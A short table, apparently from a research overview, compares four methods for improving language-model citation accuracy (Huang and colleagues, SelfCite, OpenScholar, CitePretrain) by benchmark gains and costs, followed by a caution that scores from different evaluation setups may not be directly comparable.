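| Automatic rewards (Huang and colleagues) | LLaMA-2-7B, 2024, ExpertQA | Supported sentences: 51.3% → 66.1% | Answers shrank from 3.4 to 2.9 sentences |
| Reward for influence (SelfCite) | LongCite-8B, 2025, LongBench-Cite | F1: 73.8 → 77.9 | Further training; slightly longer citations |
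| Feedback on a draft (OpenScholar) | GPT-4o, 2024, computer science | F1: 31.0 → 39.5 | Up to four more model calls, plus searches |
| Citing from memory (CitePretrain) | Qwen2.5-7B, 2025, scientific papers | Precision: 2.4 → 32.6 | About seven times as much added training text |

Even rows that share a benchmark may not be directly comparable. LongCite-8B scored 72.0 on LongBench-Cite in its developers' test and 73.8 in SelfCite's test. This 1.8-point difference is almost half as large as the gain from SelfCite's training.
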